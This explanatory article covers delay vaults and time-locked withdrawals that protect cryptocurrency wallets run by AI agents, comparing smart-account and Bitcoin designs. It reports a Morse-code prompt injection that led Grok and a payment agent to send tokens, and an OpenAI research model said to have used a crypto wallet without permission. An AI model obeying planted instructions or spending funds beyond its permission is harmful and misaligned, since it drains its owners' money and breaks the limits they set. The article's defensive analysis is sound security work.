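# Time-locked withdrawals and delay vaults for wallets run by AI agents

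## What is a delay vault, and why would an agent's wallet need one?

A delay vault is a cryptocurrency account that holds certain withdrawals for a fixed time before they go through, during which someone can cancel them. The owner decides in advance which withdrawals to delay, typically the large or unusual ones, and small routine payments go through at once. The idea is older than AI agents, and people first used it to protect their own savings and the funds of shared projects. It matters for agents because software now signs payments by itself, on networks where payments can't be reversed.

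### Keys, accounts and finality

A blockchain is a public ledger of balances and transfers that many computers keep in step without a central operator. To move money on it, a person or program signs the instruction with a private key, which is a long secret number. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain that also runs programs, the key is 64 hexadecimal characters long. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's documentation, states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". The money stays on the ledger, and anyone with the key can transfer it. Strictly speaking, a wallet is the application a person or program uses to manage an account, though most people also call the account a wallet.

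Ethereum has two kinds of account. A private key alone controls the ordinary kind, so anyone with a copy of the key has the same power as the owner. Consensys, an Ethereum software company, calls these accounts simple and secure but rigid, because they cannot contain rules about time, approvals or spending limits. The other kind has no private key of its own and is controlled by program code, which can give different keys different powers. For example, one key may spend up to a limit, while another may only cancel. When such an account holds someone's money, it is called a smart account, and a delay vault on Ethereum is a smart account with a waiting rule in its code. Bitcoin has no such accounts but can achieve a similar result in other ways.

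Companies that sell wallets for agents build them largely around stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value against a reference asset, nearly always the US dollar. Around $320 billion worth of stablecoins were in circulation at the end of May 2026, according to *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' annual report.

A sender cannot reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it. Ethereum's *Frequently asked questions* explain that nobody has the authority to undo an entry because no organisation or person owns the network. A sender can replace a transfer that is stuck waiting for confirmation, but once it is confirmed, the usual course is to ask the recipient for the money back.

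Stablecoins are a partial exception, since their issuers can freeze the balance at a particular address, and the BIS notes that they have done so in many cases. A freeze stops stolen money from moving but does not by itself return it, and it may come late. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, has a policy of blocking addresses to comply with a law or legal order. Gizmodo (2026) reported that in April 2026 thieves took roughly $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading platform, within 12 minutes, then moved about $232 million in USDC to another blockchain through Circle's own transfer service. An agent's wallet would have the same timing problem, since a court order would not arrive within 12 minutes.

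### How an agent comes to sign

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of blockchain agents, sorts them by autonomy. Some only answer questions about balances and prices. Others turn an explicit command, such as an order to swap one token for another, into a transaction. The most autonomous pursue a goal over time, such as keeping a portfolio in balance. The last two kinds need transactions signed, and *SoK* warns that this often requires giving the agent access to the user's private key, which makes the agent a target.

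Giving an agent a wallet takes little effort. In the documentation for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, the owner installs a ready-made wallet "skill" with one command, then tells the agent in plain language to sign in with an email address and send 10 USDC to somebody. In the crudest setup, the private key is stored in a file on the agent's machine. Coinbase's Erik Reppel has said that most agents with wallets work this way, HODL FM reported.

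*Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes an alternative that Coinbase sells. The private key stays in the company's infrastructure, where the model never sees it, and the owner sets a maximum per session and per transaction. Circle offers something similar. Under either arrangement, the agent can still send money once it has logged in, so it has an agent key, meaning the signing key or credential an agent uses to propose or send transactions. Hiding the private key from the model makes the private key harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a logged-in agent from sending the wrong payment.

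An agent's wallet can lose its funds in four main ways. First, a thief may steal the key or the login. AIXBT, an agent that held its own ether, lost about $100,000 in 2025. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, class the case as a command injection, while *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a blog post, traces it to an intruder with a valid login to the agent's dashboard. Second, a stranger may plant instructions in text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. In May 2026 a message in Morse code on the social network X led the chatbot Grok and a payment agent, Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) valued at $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* pointed out that nobody had stolen a private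 key. Third, the agent may sign a malicious token approval, a standing permission that lets somebody else's contract withdraw tokens later with no further signature. Fourth, the agent may make a mistake. In February 2026 a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, worth roughly $250,000 according to Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, and $450,000 according to Marino and Juels.

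*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, warns that a manipulated agent could drain a wallet before any human could intervene. A delay vault is meant to give a human time to do so.

### One theft, told twice

Suppose an agent manages $100,000 in stablecoins in an ordinary account, with the private key stored on disk. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an intruder copies the key and transfers the whole balance to an address they control. The network confirms the transfer within minutes. When the owner wakes at 8 a.m. and finds the account empty, they can message the unknown recipient, go to the police, or ask the issuer to freeze the stablecoins. But by then the thief has had six hours to exchange them for assets that no issuer can freeze.

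Suppose the same $100,000 is in a delay vault with a 24-hour hold. The owner has left $2,000 as instant float, money the agent can spend without a hold. The intruder steals the agent key at the same hour and takes the $2,000 immediately. For the other $98,000, the account's code accepts only a request, which goes into the queue, the public list of requested transfers that the account has not yet executed. The cooldown, the minimum time between queuing a request and executing it, will end at 2 a.m. on Sunday.

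In the meantime, a watcher sends the owner an alert. The watcher is a person or service that checks the queue for unwanted transfers. The owner reads the alert at 8 a.m. and stops the transfer with the canceller, a separate key or group of keys with that power. The loss is $2,000. The owner should replace the agent key during the eighteen hours left in the hold, because the intruder can otherwise file another request.

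The better result depends on keeping the canceller key separate from the agent key and on someone checking the queue before the hold ends. If both keys had been on the same disk, the intruder would have had both, and could perhaps have used the canceller key to block the owner's own attempts to move the money. If nobody had checked the queue before Sunday, the intruder would have taken the whole $100,000, one day later than from the ordinary account. The hold also delays honest payments. If the agent had needed $98,000 that Saturday to settle a purchase, the seller would have waited until Sunday. Owners can reduce these delays with an allowlist of recipients or contracts that they have approved in advance and that the code may exempt from the wait.

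The code delays the transfer by 24 hours regardless of why the agent's key signed it, whether the cause was a stolen key, a planted message or a misplaced decimal point. This matters especially for agents, because anyone filtering out malicious prompts has to anticipate the trick, and few people would have anticipated Morse code. A malicious token approval is harder to handle, because no money moves when the agent signs it. A delay helps there only if it covers the approval as well as the later withdrawal.

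Whether a hold would have saved the money in the real cases is guesswork. Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of the token, which almost any definition of a large transfer would have caught. Grok's wallet is less clear. Bankr's founder said that it had no administrator at xAI, the company behind Grok, and that Grok's account on X controlled it entirely, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. A queued transfer might have sat there with nobody to cancel it. (About 80% of those funds came back anyway, after the fact.)

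### Caps, approvals, delays and date locks

A delay is different from a spending limit or a lock, though people often speak of it as a kind of either. We can compare the three by imagining that someone steals an agent's key to a wallet holding $100,000.

A spending cap limits how much can leave the wallet in one transaction, session or day. Under a cap of $5,000 a day, the intruder can take $5,000 on the first day and empty the wallet in twenty days unless somebody notices. The cap limits the first day's loss even if nobody is watching, but it also blocks the legitimate $98,000 payment until the owner raises the cap.

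An approval control, which is unrelated to the malicious token approval described above, requires a second consent before the transfer executes. That consent may come from the owner's phone or from another signer of a multi-signature wallet, an account whose transfers several keys must authorise together. Without it, the intruder cannot complete the transfer. However, someone must act on every covered payment, including legitimate ones, and a person who receives many such requests may start to agree without reading them.

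With a delay, the transfer goes through a set time after the request unless someone objects. Honest payments therefore arrive late, but nobody has to approve them.

A date lock prevents everyone, including the owner, from withdrawing funds until a fixed date. A delay, by contrast, starts with each withdrawal request. A date lock has no canceller because there is no pending request to cancel. An intruder with the owner's key can take nothing before the date, but once it arrives, either of them can withdraw, and whoever signs first takes the money. A date lock suits savings but is of no use for funds that an agent is supposed to spend.

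The controls are easy to combine. A cap can set how much the agent can withdraw immediately, a delay can apply to any amount above the cap, and changes to the rules themselves can require approval.

Approvals and delays differ in what happens when nobody responds. A held transfer runs by default if it executes unless someone cancels it, as in the example vault, and stops by default if it executes only once someone approves it. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, uses the second rule. It puts every action through eight fixed checks, including a limit per transaction, an allowlist of addresses and a review of first payments, and sends any action that fails a check to the owner's device for explicit approval. A vault with a waiting period could also use this rule by letting unsigned requests lapse when the cooldown ends. When the owner is asleep or ill, a vault that runs by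 default lets a theft through, while one that stops by default leaves a bill unpaid or a trade unmade. Losing the approving device is worse under the second rule, because the covered money stays where it is until the owner finds another way in.

### What Marino and Juels propose

Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech wrote the fullest argument that agents with cryptocurrency need special guardrails. Their position paper, posted in July 2025 and revised in 2026, argues from the properties of blockchains and does not test any defence. Nobody can halt transactions on a blockchain or alter its records, its users go by pseudonyms, and its contracts pay out automatically to parties who need not trust each other. Marino and Juels argue that these properties make harm unusually hard to detect and reverse when agents make errors, fall under an attacker's control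 or pursue goals their developers did not intend. They mostly consider harm to other people. In their running example, an agent told to grow its holdings launches a pyramid scheme that nobody can take down.

As guardrails, they want researchers to explore limits on an agent's funding and spending, multi-signature wallets in which a human or a more trusted agent must also sign, reversible transactions, and kill switches for smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain. They suggest that platforms able to freeze funds could demand evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check, when a transaction looks anomalous. They also want research into how agents might deceive people into rubber-stamping transactions. They would apply the guardrails only to agents because they expect the blockchain community to reject broader controls.

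A cancellable delay is not on their list. The nearest item is the reversible transaction, which sends the money and then brings it back, so it requires a token or ledger that permits reversal. A delay vault keeps the money in the sender's account until the wait is over, so it works with ordinary, irreversible transfers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also omits the cancellable hold from its list of what an agent's wallet should support, which includes spending caps, time limits, allowlists, emergency revocation and human approval thresholds. But its reasoning would allow for one. It argues that hard constraints should sit as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still apply when the software directing the agent misbehaves, and a waiting rule in a smart account's code is about as close as a constraint can get.

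Marino and Juels also separate agents that are given access to cryptocurrency from agents that obtain access on their own. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model working on a trading app used a crypto wallet without permission to pay fees on an Ethereum test network. The tokens had little real-world value. A delay vault around the funds that a developer assigns to such a model would not have prevented this. The wallet the model used would have needed its own delay, because the waiting rule applies only to the account whose code contains it.

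## How does a smart account hold and cancel a transfer?

Programmers have put waiting rules in several places, and much of their work concerns the Safe (formerly Gnosis Safe), a widely used multi-signature smart account. A Safe has a list of owners and executes a transaction after a set number of them, the quorum, have signed it. It also accepts add-ons called modules and guards. A module is a contract or key that can start transactions without the owners' signatures, and a delay can sit between the module and the Safe. A guard is a contract that the Safe calls before it executes a transaction its owners have signed, and it can block one that hasn't waited long enough. An older method puts the money in a separate contract, called a timelock, which sends it on after the wait.

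The programmers designed these contracts for shared treasuries and protocols rather than AI agents, so how the contracts would handle an agent key is inferred from their code.

### The Zodiac Delay Modifier

Gnosis Guild publishes the Delay Modifier as part of Zodiac, its set of Safe add-ons. To use it for an agent, the owner enables the modifier as a module on the Safe, then enables the agent key as a module on the modifier. The agent key then has no direct control over the Safe and can only send requests to the modifier. The money stays in the Safe throughout.

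Whoever sets up the modifier chooses a cooldown, an optional expiration and an owner, which may be the Safe itself or another address. According to Gnosis Guild's tutorial *Delay Modifier*, a Safe's signers can install it by entering the two durations in a web form and signing one transaction. The owner can cancel a transfer. Because the modifier has no role that can only cancel, the owner can also change the cooldown and decide which modules may make requests.

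The contract is short enough to follow function by function. Gnosisscan, a website that displays contracts and transactions on the Gnosis Chain blockchain, publishes the full source code beside the record of one deployed copy.

The agent starts a request by calling `execTransactionFromModule`. The call contains the recipient, an amount of the network's own currency, any data for the recipient's code, and a flag for the type of call. For a stablecoin payment, the recipient is the token's contract and the amount is zero, because the data contains the real payee and sum. The flag shows whether the call is an ordinary call, which sends an instruction to another contract, or a delegate call, which runs the other contract's code with the Safe's own powers and can therefore do far more than move one sum of money.

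The modifier first checks that the caller is an enabled module or is submitting a request that an enabled module has signed. Each signature works only once. The contract then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the four items, and stores it with the current time under the next free number in the queue. It also publishes the full details in an event, a log entry that programs outside the blockchain can read.

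Finally, the function returns "success", which here means only that the request is in the queue. The modifier copies the Safe's interface, where "success" would mean that the transaction had gone through. An agent that interprets it that way would record a bill as paid a day early, or tell a supplier that the money had arrived.

The function doesn't check the size of the payment, so a $5 request waits as long as one for $98,000. The $2,000 instant float in the earlier example would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as a small second wallet.

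The contract checks the time only when somebody calls `executeNextTx`, which anyone may do. The caller has to supply the four items again because the contract has kept only their hash. The function checks that the queue is not empty, the cooldown has passed, the request has not expired, and the hash of the supplied items matches the stored one. It then moves its counter to the next request and passes the transaction to the Safe. If the transaction fails there, the network undoes the whole call, including the change to the counter, so the failed request stays at the head of the queue.

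Open execution is convenient because the agent doesn't have to sign a second time and a simple bot can send each payment once its wait is over. But a thief who gets a request into the queue doesn't need another key either, and in June 2026 a theft went through a Delay Modifier. A transfer held this way runs by default, although someone must still send the transaction that executes it.

Gnosisscan lists five pairs of transactions for the live copy between October 2025 and January 2026, each a request followed by an execution 3 minutes and 5 seconds later. The identical gaps suggest a three-minute cooldown and a program that was ready to execute as soon as it ended. The record doesn't show whether a person or an agent controlled the account.

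If the owner sets an expiration, it starts when the cooldown ends and must last at least 60 seconds. With a 24-hour cooldown and a two-hour expiration, a request made at 10:00 on Monday can execute between 10:00 and noon on Tuesday. After noon the request can no longer execute, and anyone may call `skipExpired` to move the queue past it. If the expiration is zero, requests stay valid forever. An expiration prevents somebody from executing a forgotten request months later, but it's little help against a thief, who will act as soon as the cooldown ends.

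The contract keeps a single cooldown for the whole queue and reads it when executing a request, so a change applies to requests that are already waiting. An owner who finds a suspicious request on Monday can raise the cooldown from one day to three and have until Thursday to investigate, but every legitimate payment in the queue also waits longer. Lowering the cooldown to zero would make everything in the queue executable immediately.

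### Three transfers, one of them malicious

The Delay Modifier executes requests in the order they entered the queue and has no function that cancels one chosen request. The owner cancels requests by using `setTxNonce` to move the counter that marks the next request to execute past them. (A nonce is a number used once, here a place in the queue.) The new value must be higher than the current one, so a skipped request never comes back. It also can't go past the end of the queue, so the owner can't cancel future requests.

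Suppose the cooldown is 24 hours and queued transfers don't expire. At 9:00 on Monday the agent queues transfer A, $20,000 to a supplier. At 10:00 an intruder with a stolen copy of the agent key queues transfer B, $60,000 to their own address. At 11:00 the agent queues transfer C, $10,000 to another supplier. The transfers are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the counter is at 0. The owner notices B at noon.

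| What the owner does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the counter to 2 at noon on Monday | Cancelled | Cancelled | Can execute from 11:00 on Tuesday |
| Executes A at 9:00 on Tuesday, then moves the counter to 2 before 10:00 | Paid | Cancelled | Can execute from 11:00 on Tuesday |
| Moves the counter to 3 at noon on Monday | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Nothing | Paid | Stolen from 10:00 on Tuesday | Can execute from 11:00 on Tuesday, if enough money is left |

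If the owner cancels B immediately, A is cancelled too, because the counter can't reach C without passing both. The agent would then have to request A again and wait another 24 hours. To keep A, the owner has to leave B in the queue overnight and cancel it within a single hour on Tuesday morning. An owner who misses that hour loses $60,000, while cancelling both only delays a $20,000 payment, so most people should probably cancel both on Monday.

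C keeps its original starting time in either case, so cancelling B doesn't restart C's wait. But C can never execute before B. If B is bound to fail, for instance because it exceeds the Safe's balance, it will stay at the head of the queue after A has gone and block C until the owner skips B. With no expiration, that could last indefinitely. Somebody with the agent key can therefore block the queue without being able to steal from the account.

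The owner must also disable the stolen key. `disableModule` stops the key from making new requests, but requests already in the queue can still execute because `executeNextTx` never checks whether the module that made them is still enabled. To clear everything, the owner should disable the key first and then move the counter to the end of the queue. If the owner moves the counter first, the intruder could add another request before the key is disabled.

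### Optimism's Timelock Guard

The Delay Modifier delays transactions that modules start, but many Safes have no modules, and their owners sign every transaction themselves. A developer on the Safe project's forum found the Delay Modifier rather convoluted to set up for such a wallet and wrote a guard instead (*An easy to use timelock for the Safe Wallet*). The trading protocol 0x had a similar guard by March 2025. Dedaub's audit, *0x Timelock Gnosis Guard* (2025), reports that this guard makes transactions queue and wait, lets the owners cancel them, and forbids all delegate calls. The audit found no problems in the code.

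Optimism, a project that runs a blockchain on top of Ethereum, has since built a more elaborate version, which *Timelock Guard* (Cuesta Cañada, February 2026) explains. The owners sign a transaction as usual until they have a quorum. Someone then submits the signed transaction to the guard, which checks the signatures with the Safe's own code and stores the transaction along with the earliest time it may execute.

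When the delay ends, an owner sends the transaction to the Safe in the usual way. Before executing it, the Safe calls the guard's `checkTransaction` function, which blocks any transaction that nobody has scheduled, that is still waiting, or that the owners have cancelled. The guard has no execute function, and the owners don't need to sign again.

A transaction can enter this queue only once. Otherwise, anyone who had seen the signatures could resubmit a cancelled transfer, or resubmit a waiting one to restart its delay. The Delay Modifier has no such rule, so a key that is still enabled can request the same transfer any number of times.

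Only a current owner may execute a held transfer. Optimism's *Safer Safes*, the design's specification, explains that an attacker who had obtained signatures but no owner's key could otherwise schedule a theft and carry it out alone. MiloTruck, R0bert and Goiriz (2025) observed in *Optimism SaferSafes Security Review* that the rule also shuts out relayers, services that submit signed transactions for other people and often pay the network fee. They warned that teams might switch the guard off to get relayers back. Optimism kept the rule as a deliberate trade-off. An agent that depends on a relayer to pay its fees would need another way to execute its held transfers.

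Optimism's guard also stores the full details of every waiting transaction, which anyone can read by calling its `pendingTransactions` function. Cuesta Cañada writes that monitoring software often misses events, and that an attacker can cause it to miss them. A watcher of the Delay Modifier who misses the event for transfer B can see that request 1 exists and when it entered the queue, but can't work out the recipient or the amount from the hash. With Optimism's guard, the watcher can get both from the list. Reading the list from outside the blockchain is free, but it has no maximum length, so another contract that tried to read it during a transaction could run out of computing budget.

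Suppose the owners had signed all three transfers, after being tricked into signing B, and had scheduled them at the same times on Monday with a 24-hour delay. They can cancel B at noon without affecting A, which executes on Tuesday at 9:00, but cancelling B holds up C. A Safe numbers its owners' transactions consecutively and executes them in that order, so C can't execute until another transaction has used B's number. The owners can sign a harmless replacement with that number, but the guard delays the replacement too. If they schedule it at noon on Monday, it executes at noon on Tuesday and C follows, an hour later than planned.

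The replacement also prevents B from being executed if the owners later remove the guard. MiloTruck and colleagues pointed out that the signatures on a cancelled transaction remain valid for the Safe itself. Without the guard, an attacker could use those signatures to execute B. Once a replacement has used B's number, the Safe will not accept B.

The guard applies only to transactions that the Safe's owners sign, not to those that modules start. The human would have to make the agent key an owner for the guard to hold the agent's transfers.

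### How many signatures should it take to cancel?

In Optimism's design, the owners also cancel transactions. They sign a message that refers to the unwanted transaction, and the guard's `cancelTransaction` function counts the signatures. The required number starts at one, rises by one with each consecutive cancellation up to a cap, and returns to one after a successful execution.

Requiring many signatures to cancel a transfer would be dangerous in an emergency. A Safe might have five owners and a quorum of three, and an attacker might deceive three of them into signing a theft. If one of the three realises the mistake on Saturday night, a cancellation threshold of one lets them stop the theft alone. With a threshold of three, they would have to reach two colleagues before the delay ran out.

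A permanent threshold of one has the opposite weakness. An attacker with one stolen key couldn't take the money, but could keep anyone from using it by canceling every honest transaction, including the one that would remove the stolen key from the Safe.

The rising threshold is a compromise between these dangers. In the five-owner Safe, when the attacker uses one stolen key to cancel an honest transaction, the threshold rises to two. The other owners can then sign a new transaction and wait out the delay again, and the attacker cannot cancel it alone. Executing that transaction resets the threshold to one, so the attacker can cancel the next one. One stolen key could therefore block every second transaction until the owners remove it, which they should do in the first transaction that gets through.

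The cap depends on the size of the group. Let *n* be the number of owners and *q* the quorum. To stop a transaction simply by refusing to sign it, *n* − *q* + 1 owners have to refuse, which Optimism calls the blocking threshold. The cap is the lower of the two numbers:

cap = min(*q*, *n* − *q* + 1)

For five owners and a quorum of three, the quorum and the blocking threshold are both three, so the cancellation threshold goes 1, 2, 3 and stays there. For seven owners and a quorum of five, the blocking threshold is three, so the cap is also three. An attacker with *n* − *q* + 1 keys could already paralyse the Safe by never signing, so making cancellation harder than that would gain nothing.

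The cap doesn't protect the owners when an attacker holds a quorum of keys. With three of the five keys, the attacker could schedule three thefts at once. The two remaining owners could cancel the first with one signature and the second with two, but not the third, which would need three. Cuesta Cañada considers losing a quorum a more serious problem, best handled separately, and expects a protocol flooded with unwanted transactions to bypass the timelock and pause its operations. A private wallet has no such pause unless its owner builds one.

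The agent key can queue transfers without a human signature only if the Safe's quorum is one. The formula then caps the threshold at one, however many owners there are, so the threshold never rises. If the Safe has two owners, the agent key and a human's key, the human can cancel every theft that an intruder schedules with the agent key, but the intruder can also cancel the human's attempts to remove that key. Neither can move the money as long as both keep watching. The smallest Safe in which the threshold can rise has three owners and a quorum of two, but there the agent needs a second signature for every transfer, which makes the wallet an approval control with a delay added.

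The Delay Modifier avoids this stalemate because the agent key can make requests but cannot cancel them. Its way of cancelling is crude, but it is the better choice for a single owner with a single agent. Optimism's guard is better for a treasury that several people run together, perhaps with an agent that drafts transactions for them to sign.

### The OpenZeppelin and Compound timelocks

Cuesta Cañada presents the guard as an improvement on two older contracts. One, from the lending protocol Compound, dates from 2019 at the latest. The other is TimelockController from OpenZeppelin, a company whose contract code many projects reuse. Timelocks like these traditionally reassured a protocol's users that if its administrators tried to make a harmful rule change, they would see it coming and could withdraw their money first. An agent's owner instead wants protection from a thief or a faulty agent,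 just as Optimism wanted it from outside attackers.

In a copy of Compound's contract on the PulseChain blockchain, a single admin address queues, cancels and executes transactions. The delay must be between 2 and 30 days, and a transaction expires if nobody executes it within 14 days after the delay ends. The two-day minimum is fixed in the code, so an owner who wanted a 24-hour hold would have to change the contract before using it.

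OpenZeppelin's *Governance* describes a more flexible arrangement. Proposers schedule operations, cancellers cancel them, and executors execute them once the wait is over. The owner can open the executor role to everyone. Operations can execute in any order unless a proposer makes one depend on another, and a ready operation does not expire. If transfer B were malicious, the canceller could cancel only B, and A and C would go ahead on time.

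Cuesta Cañada makes four criticisms of the pair. The first, that the timelock needs privileged permissions over the assets or the protocol, is correct. Both contracts execute transactions in their own name, so they must hold the money or have authority over whatever does. An owner would have to move the agent's funds from its wallet into the timelock. The Delay Modifier leaves the money where it is, but it also needs broad authority, because the Safe executes the transactions it sends as a module. A guard has less authority. It can block a transaction but can't start one, so a faulty guard might freeze the money, whereas a faulty module or timelock might transfer it to someone else.

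The complaint that timelocks add several steps applies to Compound's contract when the admin is a multi-signature wallet, because the wallet's owners must sign once to queue a transaction and again, days later, to execute it. OpenZeppelin's contract avoids the second round of signing if the owner lets anyone execute transactions. Compound's contract also allows this indirectly when the admin is a voting contract. OpenZeppelin (2020) noted in an audit that anyone could make Compound's voting contract execute a proposal, and it would then pass each action to the timelock.

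Cuesta Cañada also objects that the older timelocks store only a hash, which makes scheduled transactions hard to see. Compound's contract does store just the hash with a yes-or-no mark, and OpenZeppelin's stores it with a time, but both publish the transaction details in an event. The criticism therefore holds for the standard contracts, but a project that already uses OpenZeppelin's code can fix the problem with an extension, TimelockControllerEnumerable, which returns a list of all scheduled operations much as Optimism's guard does.

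Hashes can also make a cancellation fail. Compound's cancel function takes the details of the transaction, computes their hash and marks it as no longer queued, without checking that it ever was. A canceller who got one detail wrong would see a cancellation event while the real transaction stayed in the queue. OpenZeppelin found a related problem in December 2025, when it audited a delay module for a newer family of smart accounts. Two requests could have the same effect but different hashes, because of unused bytes in the data. If a canceller's software rebuilt the data, it might produce the wrong hash, and the module would reject the cancellation. The auditors advised cancellers to copy the exact bytes from the event that announced the request. The module's developers left the behaviour unchanged because they considered it an inconvenience, not a security risk. That judgement seems too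 lenient for a vault whose owner may have time for only one attempt to cancel before the hold ends.

The fourth criticism, from Cuesta Cañada, is that cancelling requires either the same permission as scheduling or a separate privileged party. In Compound's contract, the admin both schedules and cancels. If an agent's key were the admin, it would also be the canceller, which would defeat the purpose of the hold.

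OpenZeppelin's contract fits the second description because it has a canceller role. Optimism did not want a parallel structure just for cancellations, but an agent's owner does, so that one key can only request transfers and another can only cancel them. By default, however, the contract makes every proposer a canceller too at setup. OpenZeppelin warns that this can lead to a "proposer fight", in which proposers cancel one another's operations, including those that would remove them. An intruder with the agent key could do the same to the owner. The owner should therefore remove the canceller role from the agent key before depositing any money.

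The organisation behind the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which lets people use readable names in place of long addresses, faced a similar problem. It wanted a small group to be able to cancel harmful transactions in its timelock, but the proposer role would also have let the group add transactions. ENS describes its solution as an intermediate contract that can only cancel transactions, and only when the group's Safe instructs it to. After two years, anyone may revoke the contract's power to cancel. An owner could put a similar contract in front of the Delay Modifier to let a watcher skip requests without being able to change the cooldown.

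The table lists who holds each power in the four designs.

| Design | Who may queue | Who may cancel | Who may execute after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zodiac Delay Modifier | An enabled module, such as the agent key, or anyone delivering a request that the module signed | The modifier's owner, by moving the counter forward | Anyone |
| Optimism's Timelock Guard | Anyone with a quorum of the owners' signatures | The Safe's owners, with one signature at first and more after each consecutive cancellation, up to the cap | A current owner of the Safe, with a quorum of signatures |
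| OpenZeppelin's TimelockController | Proposers | Cancellers, who include every initial proposer by default | Executors, or anyone if the owner opens the role |
| Compound's Timelock | The admin | The admin | The admin |

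## How do Bitcoin vaults work without smart accounts?

Bitcoin has no account code that could hold a request in a queue. Its ledger records individual coins instead of balances. A coin here is an amount of any size that one transaction has created and no later transaction has spent. Each coin has a short program, called its script, that sets the conditions for spending it, usually a signature from a particular key.

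A script ordinarily controls who may spend a coin but not where the money may go. Blockstream's *Covenants in Elements Alpha* points out that anyone who meets the script's conditions may create any transaction with the funds. A thief with the right key can therefore send everything to their own address.

Bitcoin scripts can include a relative timelock, which prevents a coin from being spent in a particular way until a set number of blocks after the coin's creation. (The network confirms transactions in batches called blocks, about ten minutes apart.) This alone doesn't make a delay vault, because a vault needs a clock that starts when somebody asks to withdraw, and the timelock starts when the owner receives the coin. Poinsot (2023) explained the problem using Liana, a wallet with a recovery path that opens when such a timelock expires. The owner has to keep moving coins to stop that path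 from opening.

### A withdrawal in two steps

Bitcoin vaults delay a withdrawal by splitting it into two transactions. The first, called the unvault transaction, spends the coin in the vault and creates a new one that can be spent in two ways. The payment can go through only after a relative timelock expires. The recovery path is available immediately and, in most designs, sends the coin to an address that the owner fixed in advance. Because the timelock counts from the creation of the new coin, the delay starts at the withdrawal, even if the money has been in the vault for years.

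Suppose the 2 a.m. Saturday theft happens again, this time with $98,000 worth of bitcoin and a timelock of 144 blocks, about a day. The intruder broadcasts the unvault transaction, and a watcher sees it on the ledger. At 8 a.m. the owner broadcasts a recovery transaction, which moves the coin to an address whose key is on paper in a safe. The intruder's payment can never go through, because the recovery transaction has already spent the coin.

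Cancelling a withdrawal therefore means moving the money to the recovery address rather than deleting a request. The stolen key can't spend the coins once they arrive there, whereas with the Delay Modifier an intruder whose key still works can queue the same theft again. But a false alarm is more trouble, since the owner has to fetch the key from the safe and set up the vault again. Most designs also let the owner destroy the money so that the thief can't profit, according to Bitcoin Optech, a technical newsletter.

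This works only if the coin in the vault can't be spent except through the unvault transaction. MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* defines a covenant as a spending condition that restricts the next transaction itself, such as its recipients and amounts. Bitcoin's scripts cannot directly express a covenant, so vault designers have mostly looked for substitutes.

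### The 2016 covenant proposal

Möser, Eyal and Sirer published the first formal design in 2016, in *Bitcoin Covenants*. They proposed CheckOutputVerify, a new opcode (an instruction that scripts can use). It checks that a given output of the spending transaction has the required amount and a script matching a required pattern. The pattern can include itself, so a covenant can apply to every later transaction in a chain.

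In one Bitcoin vault design, a withdrawal waits for a set period, such as 100 blocks (about 17 hours). During the wait, the owner can use a separate recovery key to redirect the coin. Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) compares this to reporting a stolen credit card to the bank.

The recovery key sends the coin into another waiting period with the same rules, not to a fixed address, and the 100 blocks start again. A thief who steals both keys can also restart the wait, so the thief and the owner can block each other's withdrawals indefinitely. Much like in the stalemate in a two-owner Safe with Optimism's guard, the thief can't take the money but can keep the owner from using it, and might demand a share to stop. Möser and colleagues argued that blackmail is less attractive than theft because the thief has to contact the victim, which gives investigators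 a lead, but an AI agent's owner would still have lost the use of the money. Fixing the recovery address in advance prevents this stalemate, provided the thief doesn't also have the key to that address.

### Vaults from pre-signed transactions

Owners can build a vault under Bitcoin's existing rules by signing the permitted transactions in advance and then deleting the signing key. The owner's software creates a temporary key, prepares a deposit to it, and signs the unvault and recovery transactions. It deletes the key before broadcasting the deposit, so the coin can move only through the transactions already signed. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023), a history of these designs, credits an early prototype to a developer named Bishop.

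The method is secure only if every copy of the temporary key is deleted, because anyone who has one can send the coin anywhere. *BIP 345* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023), a proposal to change Bitcoin's rules, lists further drawbacks. The owner must repeat the procedure for every deposit and store the signed transactions for as long as the vault exists, because the money is lost without them. A second deposit to the same address is also lost, since no signed transaction covers it and the key is gone.

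Revault, a custody system for groups, avoids deleting keys by combining pre-signed transactions with a strict multi-signature policy. A thief would need several people's keys to sign a different transaction. This suits a company with several signers better than one person with one agent.

A newer variant uses outside co-signers. In January, Bitcoin Optech (2026) described a prototype by Johan Halseth in which the co-signers learn as little as possible about the money. Before they sign a withdrawal, they require a zero-knowledge proof showing that the transaction contains the correct timelock without revealing the rest. The prototype runs only on test networks. A draft standard by Luke Carriere would let a wallet use any compatible co-signer, and it requires at least one way to spend without a co-signer. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported in November that it is still undecided whether that fallback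 must have a timelock. A delay vault would need one, because otherwise a thief could use the fallback to skip the wait.

### Fees, amounts and the hot wallet

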